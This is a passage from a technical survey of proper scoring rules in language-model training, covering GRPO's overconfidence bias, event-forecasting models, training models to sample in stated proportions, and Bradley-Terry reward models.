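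The division removes the difference in size between gains and losses that gave the honest report the best average score. The report of 0.8 loses three times as much on a dry day as it gains on a wet day, but after the division the loss and the gain are the same size. Training then favors whichever report scores better more often. When two reports differ, the higher one scores better on the 70% of days that are wet, so training on pairs drives the report to the top of the scale, as the linear score did.

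Mathematics problems don't show this effect, because their answers are fixed. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the division, GRPO roughly maximises the arcsine of the square root of the probability of answering correctly, instead of the probability. This quantity increases with the probability, so the division doesn't change the best policy for any single question. It only changes how much each question counts relative to the others. When the outcome is random, it also changes how much wet days count relative to dry days within the same question.

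### The tilted target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out what the division elicits when there are many possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's various reports would get if k occurred. In large groups, the division pushes the policy towards the target

q̃(k) = [q(k)/σₖ] / Σⱼ [q(j)/σⱼ].

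In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to each spread σ to avoid dividing by zero. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the spreads are 0.1 and 0.3, dividing each probability by its spread gives 7 and 1. The target for the first outcome is then 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875. The target equals the true probability only if all the spreads are equal.

The spreads depend on what the policy currently reports. For a smooth proper score built from a convex curve G, raising a report slightly above p improves its wet-day score at the rate (1 − p)·G″(p) and worsens its dry-day score at the rate p·G″(p). If the policy's reports cluster around 0.7, the wet-day and dry-day spreads are in the ratio 3 to 7, which puts the target at 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target moves to 0.93, then to 0.97, and on towards certainty. Each step multiplies the target odds of rain by 7/3, whichever smooth, strictly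 proper score the developer chose.

Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback loop by simulating GRPO's advantages under the log score. A policy that spreads its reports evenly from 0.01 to 0.99 gets nearly correct advantages. As its reports gather around the true probability, the division makes the advantages of more extreme reports too high, and this bias grows as the policy becomes more extreme. They saw the same pattern with the Brier loss and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper scores in general. The calculation above supports this conjecture for reports that cluster tightly.

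The target can also be less extreme than the truth. If the chance of rain is 0.7 but the reports cluster around 0.3, the target is 0.5. Ye and colleagues show that the division always sharpens the target when likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but may otherwise flatten the distribution or move probability from one outcome to another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes a case where the division flattens the distribution when there is a bonus for varied answers. With groups of four, one answer's share should settle at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

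The formula describes the direction of training at one moment. The spreads change as the policy changes, and the whole run does not maximise any single objective. The formula also assumes that every report in a group rests on the same evidence, which is false when a model does its own research and each attempt finds different articles.

### Tests on synthetic data and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on data with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a report between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. The reward was the log score. They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on results from real laboratory experiments to predict the probability that turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect the activity of a set of other genes. They compared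 GRPO with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and PPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Synthetic data: ECE | Synthetic data: accuracy | Gene task: ECE | Gene task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

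After training with standard GRPO on the synthetic data, the model reported 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. A model that is always 99% sure and right 75% of the time has a calibration error of 0.24, which matches the table. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a report falls, so this overconfidence does not affect it.

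The gene result probably overstates the damage a careful developer would see. The standard GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, and a developer watching it would have stopped sooner than Bereket and Leskovec, who evaluated a late version to see where the model would end up.

Several later projects dropped the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops it because dividing can magnify tiny differences between Brier rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for faithful expression of uncertainty by 0.06 on average. Developers who want to keep rewards on a stable scale could instead divide by one running standard deviation for all questions, which scales the rewards for a question's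 possible outcomes by the same factor. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this with vision models, but in its test the difference from GRPO's own scaling was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### Training models to forecast events

Event forecasting is the clearest practical case, since nobody knows the true probabilities and each question has only one outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and received a Brier reward once the outcome was known. Each question appeared only once in training, because on a second pass the model simply learned the outcomes.

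With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. These shares alone don't measure calibration, because an extreme forecast can be correct, but reporting exactly 0 for an event that is only unlikely is a clear error. The model trained with standard GRPO did this when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. It called the probability "almost zero" and then reported 0.000.

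Removing the division sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese or produce broken sentences, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. They then trained the model on about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. This version of GRPO reached a Brier loss of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 before training. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate, with a Brier loss of 0.151.

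Strict properness doesn't determine how stable training is either. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports training gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, on about 10,000 questions without the division. Training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded, which makes the gradients less noisy. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8. Mantic also had to correct for a different bias, which arises because the software that samples a model's outputs and the software that trains it can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch distorts the gradient whatever the reward.

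When a question is open-ended, such as who will become prime minister, the model has to find an answer as well as a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles and also trained without the division. Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration. The RLCR reward alone made the model explore too little on hard questions, which fits the reward's weak incentive to improve a small chance of being right. They therefore added a second point for a correct answer.

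Comparisons between models can make a forecaster look better than it is. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web before it forecasts, and reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier loss of 0.254 was slightly lower than that of every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues excluded those that were nearly settled according to the market and hid the market price from the models. But a forecaster who says 50% every time would still have done better, with a Brier loss of 0.25.

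### Missing information and misreporting

A model that does its own research can forecast badly because it missed relevant articles or because it drew the wrong probability from those it found. Ye and colleagues show that the expected penalty under a proper score splits exactly into these two parts. The *information gap* is the divergence between the best forecast from everything published by the forecast date and the best forecast from what the model read. The *reporting gap* is the divergence between the best forecast from what the model read and the forecast it reported.

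Suppose the full news record would justify a 90% forecast on half of all occasions and a 50% forecast on the other half, but the articles the model reads don't distinguish between them. The model's best report is then 70%, and its average information gap under the Brier loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If it reports 80% instead, it adds a reporting gap of 0.1², or 0.01. Training on a proper score can reduce the sum of the two gaps by improving either the research or the report. Separating the loss into these two gaps requires that no article reveals the outcome ahead of time.

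AlphaBet trains GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter language model, to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and report a probability for each outcome. The model forecasts each of 1,028 events on several dates, using only the news available by each date. All the forecasts for an event can be scored against its final outcome, because the score is proper given the information available on each date.

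On 230 later events, training reduced AlphaBet's Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale of 0 to 2. Calling every outcome equally likely gives 0.771, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools. On a second benchmark, FutureX, AlphaBet's loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528. A version trained on one date per event reached 0.668 on the first set, so the extra dates helped, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, though that version also had about a quarter as many different forecasting tasks to learn from.

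To separate research from reporting, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching. The table shows their Brier losses.

| Articles | Untrained model's forecasts | Trained model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Found by the untrained model | 0.702 | 0.642 |
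| Found by the trained model | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Better articles reduced the loss by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles reduced it by about 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, so the improvement in research was real but small. The trained model had an advantage of 0.035 even without articles, which suggests that much of what it learned was a better default level of confidence. The reporting gap includes any failure to draw the right probability from the evidence, so closing it involves better judgement as well as more honest reporting.

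Ye and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. They produced 3,188 forecasts with each.

| Training reward | Brier loss with division | Brier loss without | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Both models trained with the division did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. In the Brier runs, roughly half of the difference comes from unusable forecasts, which receive the maximum loss of 2. Without those forecasts, the losses are about 0.71 and 0.67. The log-score runs are cleaner evidence because unusable forecasts were rare in both. In those runs, the division clearly made the probabilities themselves worse than before training. On the forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair,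 the division mostly harmed calibration by making the models overconfident, and accuracy didn't differ significantly.

### Floors, coarse scales and format penalties

The log score has no lower bound, so developers often impose one. In their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues score any probability below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%, and they prove that this makes the score improper. A model loses nothing by lowering a 0.05% report to zero, and it can add the freed probability to a more likely outcome. For a yes-or-no event, reporting zero gives a better expected score than reporting the true probability whenever the true probability is below about 0.27%.

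The effect can be much larger when there are many unlikely outcomes. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.8 and a hundred others have 0.002 each. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected score of −1.42, but reporting a probability of 1 for the first outcome gives a better expected score of −1.38.

Bereket and Leskovec avoid this by restricting the reports instead of the score. Their models can only report whole percentages from 1 to 99, so the log score never becomes infinite, and every honest report on that scale remains optimal. An event with a 0.2% chance gets a report of 1%, a small and predictable error.

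Any scale with gaps forces some rounding. Tan and colleagues prove that under the safe confidence rewards and some mild further assumptions, the best report is the allowed value just above or just below the true probability, though not necessarily the closer of the two. If 1% and 10% are neighbouring values on the scale, a model trained with the log score should report 10% for any true probability between about 4% and 10%, because the log score heavily penalizes understating a small risk. With the Brier loss, the cutoff is the midpoint, 5.5%.

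Developers also have to decide what reward to give an answer that contains no readable probability. Afifi and colleagues give 1 minus the Brier loss for a forecast and 0.55 for failing to submit one. An honest forecast always has an expected reward of at least 0.75, so a model always does better to submit one. If the reward for not submitting were 0.8, a model would do better not to submit a forecast whenever its probability was between about 28% and 72%. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe, gives malformed answers a reward of 0.

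Ye and colleagues prove that a penalty for bad formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged as long as some optimal forecaster can satisfy every formatting rule. The proof doesn't cover how the penalty affects training. In GRPO, a malformed answer with a very low reward lowers the group's mean reward, which raises the advantage of every valid forecast in the group, including the bad ones. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the same answer increases that deviation and shrinks the differences in advantage between good and bad forecasts.

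## Training a model to sample in the right proportions

The rewards in the last two sections score a probability that the model writes down. Sometimes the samples themselves must have the right proportions, as when a model simulates survey respondents, chooses where to put the correct answer to each question in a multiple-choice exam, or plays a game in which a predictable player loses.

### The gap between stating and sampling

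In tests by Arabi and colleagues, a small model put probability 0.678 on heads for a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. That looks like mere inaccuracy. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a more regular failure in GPT-4o. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one answer per call, the model answered A in all 200 calls. With the probabilities swapped, it switched to B. Its answers therefore depended on the target distribution, but it returned the mode. Told to split its answers evenly between options 1 and 5 and never to pick 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded options but always answered 1.

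Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each draw, can't fix this. On some targets, the log probabilities of the two most likely options differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* how this failure can weaken security. They told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers on each call, choosing each server equally often, so that an attacker who studied the pattern would gain nothing. If each server were equally likely to be inspected on every call, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who always picked the server that Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected least often would succeed 99.9% of the time.

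One workaround is to supply a random number in the prompt, which Gu and colleagues found the larger Qwen3 models could turn into a correct draw from a normal distribution. Letting a model run code worked less well than one might expect, because the code environment restarted in the same state on each call and kept producing the same "random" number. Asking for many draws in one reply gave roughly even proportions for simple targets, but the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten, which an opponent could easily exploit. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that nobody can list in advance the valid outputs for a request such as "tell me a random city", so there is no list for a random number generator to choose from.

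Much of the gap appears after pretraining. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on just two digits, while the pretrained version of the same model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released each stage of training, shows where the error accumulates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports the average total variation distance to five target distributions after each stage:

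| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance to target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Example replies | 0.321 |
| Human preferences | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The last two increases are expected, since the objectives behind them reward a single best output. The first is more surprising, because training on example replies uses the log score, which is strictly proper. But the log score elicits the distribution in the training data, which rarely contain many different replies to the same request. More training alone isn't the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540.

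The collapse also occurs in simulated surveys. When GPT-4o was called once for each of 100 simulated respondents per question, its answers differed from those of real Americans by an average distance of 0.46. When it was asked for the whole distribution in a single call, the distance was 0.22. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls made the model less repetitive, which reduced the first distance to 0.36, still above 0.22.

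### Why a loss needs two samples from the model

Suppose we want to train the sampling directly. Let π be the model's distribution over outputs and q the target. The simplest approach is to draw one output x from the model and one outcome y from the target, and charge a loss L(x, y). The expected loss is

Σ π(x)·c(x), where c(x) = Σ q(y)·L(x, y).

Here c(x) is the average loss for output x. Like expected reward, the expected loss is linear in π, so always giving the output with the lowest average loss does at least as well as any mixture. No loss of this kind can therefore be strictly proper. Collecting more outcomes from the target doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of c(x) more precise.

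A second draw from the model does help. Draw x and x′ in separate runs, compare both with the real outcome y, and charge

- 0 if either draw is right,
- 1 if both are wrong and they differ,
- 2 if both are wrong and they are the same.

The two draws match with probability Σ π(x)², which is not linear in π. The expected loss works out to Σ π(x)² − 2·Σ π(x)·q(x) + 1, which equals the model's expected Brier loss, summed over outcomes, for reporting π as its forecast. It is smallest only at π = q, even though the loss is computed without looking at the model's probabilities.

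For the rain forecast, with a 0.7 chance of rain, the expected losses are as follows.

| Share of samples reading "rain" | One draw, loss of 1 if wrong | Two draws, loss of 0, 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A model that always outputs "rain" gets both draws wrong on every dry day, while one that varies its output will often get at least one right. The draws have to come from separate runs, because a model that generated both in one reply would output "rain, dry" every time and always get one right.

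In *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner (2023) worked out in general which measures of the difference between π and q can be the expected value of a loss computed only from samples. With n draws from the model, the measure must be a polynomial in the model's probabilities of degree at most n, and the same rule holds for the target. The Brier loss has degree two in π and one in q, so it needs two draws from the model and one from the target. The full squared distance, Σ (π(x) − q(x))², needs two of each.

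The logarithm isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws can reproduce the expected log score. Kimpara and colleagues therefore make the number of draws random. They use a Poisson distribution, which gives every sample size some chance of occurring, so they can estimate every term of the infinite series for the logarithm.

The most natural shortcut, penalizing the squared distance between a sample's frequencies and q, trains the model toward the wrong proportions. Random variation in the sample adds to this distance, and a model can reduce the variation by repeating itself. Suppose a coin should land heads 10% of the time. If the loss uses the frequencies in ten draws, the model minimizes its expected loss by producing heads only 5.6% of the time. With five draws, it does so by never producing heads. Counting matches only between different draws, as the two-draw loss does, fixes this.

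### Kernel and energy scores

The two-draw loss gives no credit for being close. We can change that by replacing "the same" with a measure of similarity, called a *kernel*. Let k(x, x′) be large when two outputs are alike. The loss becomes

k(x, x′) − k(x, y) − k(x′, y),

which rewards the model for samples that resemble the real outcome and charges it for samples that resemble each other. With a kernel that is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, this is the two-draw loss minus 1. The corresponding distance between the two distributions is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, and the expected loss equals the squared MMD apart from a constant.

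For numbers, we can use the negative of the distance as the similarity. Half the resulting loss is

½·(|x − y| + |x′ − y| − |x − x′|),

and its average is the continuous ranked probability score from the earlier discussion of near misses. The same formula with distances between points in several dimensions gives the *energy score*. In one dimension the loss has a simple reading. It is zero when the outcome falls between the two draws, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, draws of 20 and 22 cost nothing, two draws of 20 cost 1, and two draws of 35 cost 14. Spreading the draws very widely doesn't pay either, because independent draws often land on the same side of the outcome, and then both are far away.

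### The witness advantage

GRPO already samples a group of outputs for each prompt, so it has the several draws that a strictly proper loss needs. It still needs a separate number for each output. Arabi and colleagues derive one from the squared distance. The rate at which Σ (π(x) − q(x))² changes with π(x) is 2·(π(x) − q(x)), so an output should get credit in proportion to how far its probability falls short of the target. The difference π(x) − q(x) is the *witness function* of the MMD with the exact-match kernel. Since we usually can't compute π(x), we estimate it from the rest of the group. Each output gets the *witness advantage*

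2·(q(x) − frequency of x among the other samples).

In a worked example from Arabi and colleagues, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a group of six samples contains three As, one B, one C and one unreadable answer. The last column shows the subtraction that GRPO performs.

| Output | Target | Frequency among the other five | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group mean |
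|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three copies) | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The update makes B and C more likely and the unreadable answer less likely. As in the shortcut above, each sample is left out when its own frequency is calculated. If it were included, the penalty for repetition would be slightly too small, and training would concentrate the model's probability.

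Subtracting the group mean brings back some of this bias, because the mean depends on the same samples it is subtracted from. For a 70/30 target, the best policy gives the more likely answer 70.3% of the time in groups of 64, 73% in groups of eight and 90% in groups of three. In groups of two, the frequencies cancel, leaving only the difference between the two target probabilities. The objective is then linear again, and the best policy always returns the mode.

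Arabi and colleagues write the known target q into the reward, but q doesn't have to be known. If we have only one real outcome y, we can replace q(x) with 1 for samples that equal y and 0 for the rest. The average over outcomes is the same. In the rain forecast, a policy that says "rain" 70% of the time would then get an average advantage of zero for both answers, before the mean is subtracted. By contrast, rewarding right answers drove the same policy to the mode.

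### Why simpler group rewards fail

Training could instead score each group of samples as a whole by how closely its frequencies match the target. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests scoring groups of samples as a possible remedy but does not test it. If every sample simply receives its group's score, the model learns nothing under GRPO, because identical rewards within a group make every advantage zero.

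Arabi and colleagues tried to make the idea work by splitting 256 samples into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This gives a coarse signal, because all 64 samples in a subgroup receive the same score. It also has the wrong optimum. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 others share the remaining 0.1. A model that always gives the common outcome is at a total variation distance of exactly 0.1 from the target. A perfect sampler scores worse, with an average distance of about 0.106, because 64 draws are too few to reproduce the small probabilities.

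Another simplification keeps a separate reward for each sample but uses only the sign of the witness advantage, which is +1 if the output is too rare among the other samples and −1 if it is too common. This fails for rare outcomes. In a group of 64, an outcome's frequency among the other 63 samples is either zero or at least 1/63, about 1.6%. For any target probability below that, the sign is +1 when the outcome is absent from the other samples and −1 when it appears. Before the mean is subtracted, the average reward therefore stays positive until the outcome has an even chance of appearing among the other samples. That happens at a probability of 1.1%, which is eleven times too high if the target is 0.1%. Keeping the size of the witness advantage prevents this, because the reward is only 0.002 when the outcome is absent and about −0.03 when one other sample has it, and the two balance at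 the right probability.

The experiments support this. On Zipf distributions, which have long tails of rare outcomes, the median total variation distance ended at 0.60 when training used only the sign of the witness advantage and 0.10 when it used the full value. On the other training distributions, the sign did almost as well (0.151 against 0.132), while the subgroup score ended at 0.55, the same as the untrained model. The subgroup score looked better on kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, where it removed 25 to 31% of the error, depending on the group size. The witness advantage removed 34 to 39%, but the difference was within the margin of error.

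### Results and costs

Arabi and colleagues compared the witness advantage with supervised training on the same distributions, which used *cross-entropy*, the expected log loss under the target. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The error in the table is a sample's total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

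| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Error with new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Error on new kinds of distribution | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval accuracy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The first two rows leave out the Zipf distributions. Cross-entropy matched the familiar distributions more closely but did serious damage elsewhere. The log score doesn't inherently cause that damage. The supervised run had a learning rate five times as high and no penalty for moving away from the original model, and Arabi and colleagues did not tune it to preserve other abilities. They note that earlier work, which trained a small set of added weights for at most 50 steps, found little change in general performance.

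The witness advantage also left a good deal of error. For a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still eight times too high. On new kinds of distribution, the method removed only 36% of the error, though the best training-free alternative, which chose a temperature for each target with knowledge of the answer, removed 19%.

It is unclear how much of this transfer comes from reading the prompt. Arabi and colleagues trained a model on a single geometric distribution, and its error on the same set fell by 33%, about as much as for a model trained on fifteen families. Most of the gain came from a family with a similar shape, and the model got worse on two others. It also sampled badly from geometric distributions whose parameter was far from the one it was trained on, so it had learned a typical shape rather than how to follow a stated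 target.

The results are stronger when the prompt lists a few options with their probabilities. Training the same small model on descriptions of coloured balls in urns and on published answers to opinion questions reduced its error from 0.33 to 0.04 on new urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 on new opinion questions. Its error also fell from 0.48 to 0.15 on book preferences by demographic group, a task absent from training. When the prompt did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, its error fell from 0.31 to 0.11. MMLU accuracy dropped by 2.1 points in these runs.

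### Supervised training on known distributions

Baldelli and colleagues used supervised training on 12 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They prompted the models for one random number from a named distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others.

One of the two methods, *soft-target* training, trains the model on the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target distribution assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 12, 0.2 to 15 and 0.3 to 30, and each digit is one token. The first digit should then be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and 5 with probability about 0.29. Training minimises the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's at each token.

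*Hard-target* training draws a number from the target distribution and trains the model to predict its digits with the ordinary log score. In expectation, this has the same optimum as training on the full list of probabilities, because the log score's penalty for a wrong report is the same KL divergence. A single drawn number carries much less information than the full list, so the hard-target runs used about ten times as many updates. But when both methods used the same number of updates, Baldelli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them.

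Both reduced the error on unseen families and parameters by a median factor of two to four. The error is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the samples would have to move to match the target distribution. The improvement persisted when the prompt was reworded. Each of the two fine-tuned models in that test had a lower error on its worst of four rewordings than the original model had on its best.

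The training also changed responses to requests with no stated distribution. When asked for a random city, animal or food, the models gave substantial probability to ten to a hundred times as many first tokens as before. This added variety doesn't show that the proportions are right, since nobody has defined the right proportions for a random city. Some models lost ability, mainly in arithmetic reasoning, but still predicted ordinary text largely as well as before. Baldelli and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may be why the decline seems milder than in Arabi and colleagues' cross-entropy run.

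### Several responses per prompt

For most requests, the only evidence about the right distribution is a set of example replies. Fine-tuning data usually pair each prompt with one reply. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask when it is worth keeping several replies per prompt.

The log score is strictly proper with one reply per prompt, so extra replies don't change the optimum. They reduce noise. With N prompts and K replies to each, the variance of the average training loss is

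V₁/N + V₂/(N·K),

where V₁ measures how much the expected loss varies between prompts and V₂ how much the loss varies between replies to the same prompt. More replies shrink only the second term. If a new prompt costs C₁ and each reply costs C₂, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

K = √[(V₂/V₁)·(C₁/C₂)].

If the two sources of variation are equal and a prompt costs 16 times as much as a reply, the best choice is four replies per prompt. This gives about a quarter less variance than one reply per prompt for the same money. Sixteen replies per prompt would be no better than one, because they leave too little money for new prompts.

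A large dataset often contains many versions of the same question, each with its own reply, so it already provides several replies per request. Accordingly, Amin and colleagues found the largest gains in their fine-tuning experiments when replies varied a lot and prompts rarely overlapped.

How developers choose the replies matters more than how many they use, because the choice can change the distribution that the log score elicits. Developers often generate many candidate replies and keep the ones that a reward model rates highest. Suppose 70% of the candidates are in one style and 30% in another, and the reward model always rates the first style slightly higher. The best of eight candidates will be in the second style only if all eight are, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. A model trained with the log score learns to match the kept replies, so it almost never uses the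 second style. Choosing from more candidates makes that style even rarer.

Amin and colleagues show that keeping K candidates at random avoids the problem, because the kept replies have the same distribution as the candidates. So the candidates must already have the right distribution. If they come from a model that has collapsed onto a few replies, keeping more of them won't restore the missing ones.

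### Scoring free text one token at a time

In principle, the two-draw loss also works for whole texts, and it needs only two texts from the model and one real text, however many texts are possible. But two long texts from the model almost never match each other or the real one, so the loss would be 1 almost every time. Although the expected loss still has the right optimum, no realistic number of samples would be enough to find it.

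Shao and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by applying a proper score at each token. A model's vocabulary is small enough to list, so we can compute the Brier loss or the spherical score from the probabilities of every possible next token and add up the results over the text. Scoring each token this way gives a new objective for these two scores, but not for the log score, because the log probability of a text is already the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The new objective is still strictly proper, since each real token is a draw from the true distribution given the text before it, and a model that gets all these conditional distributions right also gets the distribution over whole texts right.

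When a model gives the real next token a probability near zero, the log score creates a strong push to raise it. Under the Brier loss, the push is roughly proportional to the probability, so it almost vanishes. This protects the model from typing errors and other noise in the data, but the model also hardly learns from tokens it has wrongly ruled out. Shao and colleagues reported that generated text improved when they replaced the log score with either alternative, including in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those models are now old, and the log score remains the standard choice.

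Token-level training grades the model on continuations of real text, whichever scoring rule it uses. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, and small errors can lead it into passages unlike anything in the training data. Grading whole samples from the model addresses this directly, but it requires a measure of similarity that is useful even when no two texts match exactly.

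### Matching the features of whole texts

Suppose a fixed neural network turns every text x into a list of numbers φ(x), its *features*. We can then train the model to produce texts with the same average features as real ones, by minimising the squared distance between the two averages. This objective is a kernel score in which the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their features, φ(x)·φ(x′).

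*Energy-based fine-tuning* trains language models in this way. For each prompt, the model writes several continuations, and each continuation x gets a reward of the form

2·φ(x)·φ(y) − 2 × (average of φ(x)·φ(x′) over the other continuations x′),

where y is the real continuation. The first term rewards resemblance to the real text and the second charges for resemblance to the model's other samples. If the features simply identify each text, with a 1 in that text's own place and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to the witness advantage with one real outcome in place of a known target. No checker or human preference is involved, and a continuation can earn a reward without matching the real one word for word.

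The loss is always proper, because a model with the true distribution has the true average features. It is strictly proper only if no two distributions have the same average features. For example, three possible replies might have a single feature, bluntness, with values 0, 1 and 2. A model that always gives the middle reply has the same average bluntness as one that picks each extreme half the time, so both get the same loss. With n possible texts, strict propriety requires at least n − 1 features, as many numbers as it takes to specify the whole distribution. Real feature lists have perhaps a few thousand entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts, so matching their averages can't guarantee the right distribution.

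A Gaussian kernel can fix this in theory. Its value falls along a bell curve as the distance between two texts' features grows, which makes it behave like an infinitely long list of features. It gives a strictly proper loss as long as no two texts have identical features. But the network may give nearly identical features to two prescriptions that differ only in a decimal point, and then the loss hardly changes if the model mixes them in the wrong proportions.

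Developers can also add a small multiple of the token-level log score. The sum of a proper loss and a strictly proper one is strictly proper, so the true distribution is the combined objective's only optimum. But when two distributions have the same average features, only the log score distinguishes them, and with a small weight it penalizes the wrong one only slightly.

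## Learning the distribution of human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and a policy then learns from the reward model. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% prefer the other, the reward model can represent this split accurately, but the policy may still give the majority's reply almost every time.

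### Bradley-Terry rewards as forecasts

The standard reward model gives each reply y a single number r(y). Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, a random person chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

Training maximises the log score on people's choices, and this score is strictly proper for the choice probability. If people choose one option over another 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and the expected score is highest when the first option's reward exceeds the second's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the score.

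The log score elicits the split in preferences only if it is computed on the original votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent deployments first replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice. A 60–40 split then looks unanimous, so for that pair taken alone, the log score keeps improving however large the reward gap becomes.

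With three or more replies, using one number per reply also limits which preferences the model can represent. If 60% of people prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the model has to predict odds of 1.5 × 1.5 for a over c, which is 69%. Real populations may not fit this pattern. Suppose 60% of people rank the replies a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. The table shows the best Bradley-Terry fit when each pair is compared equally often.

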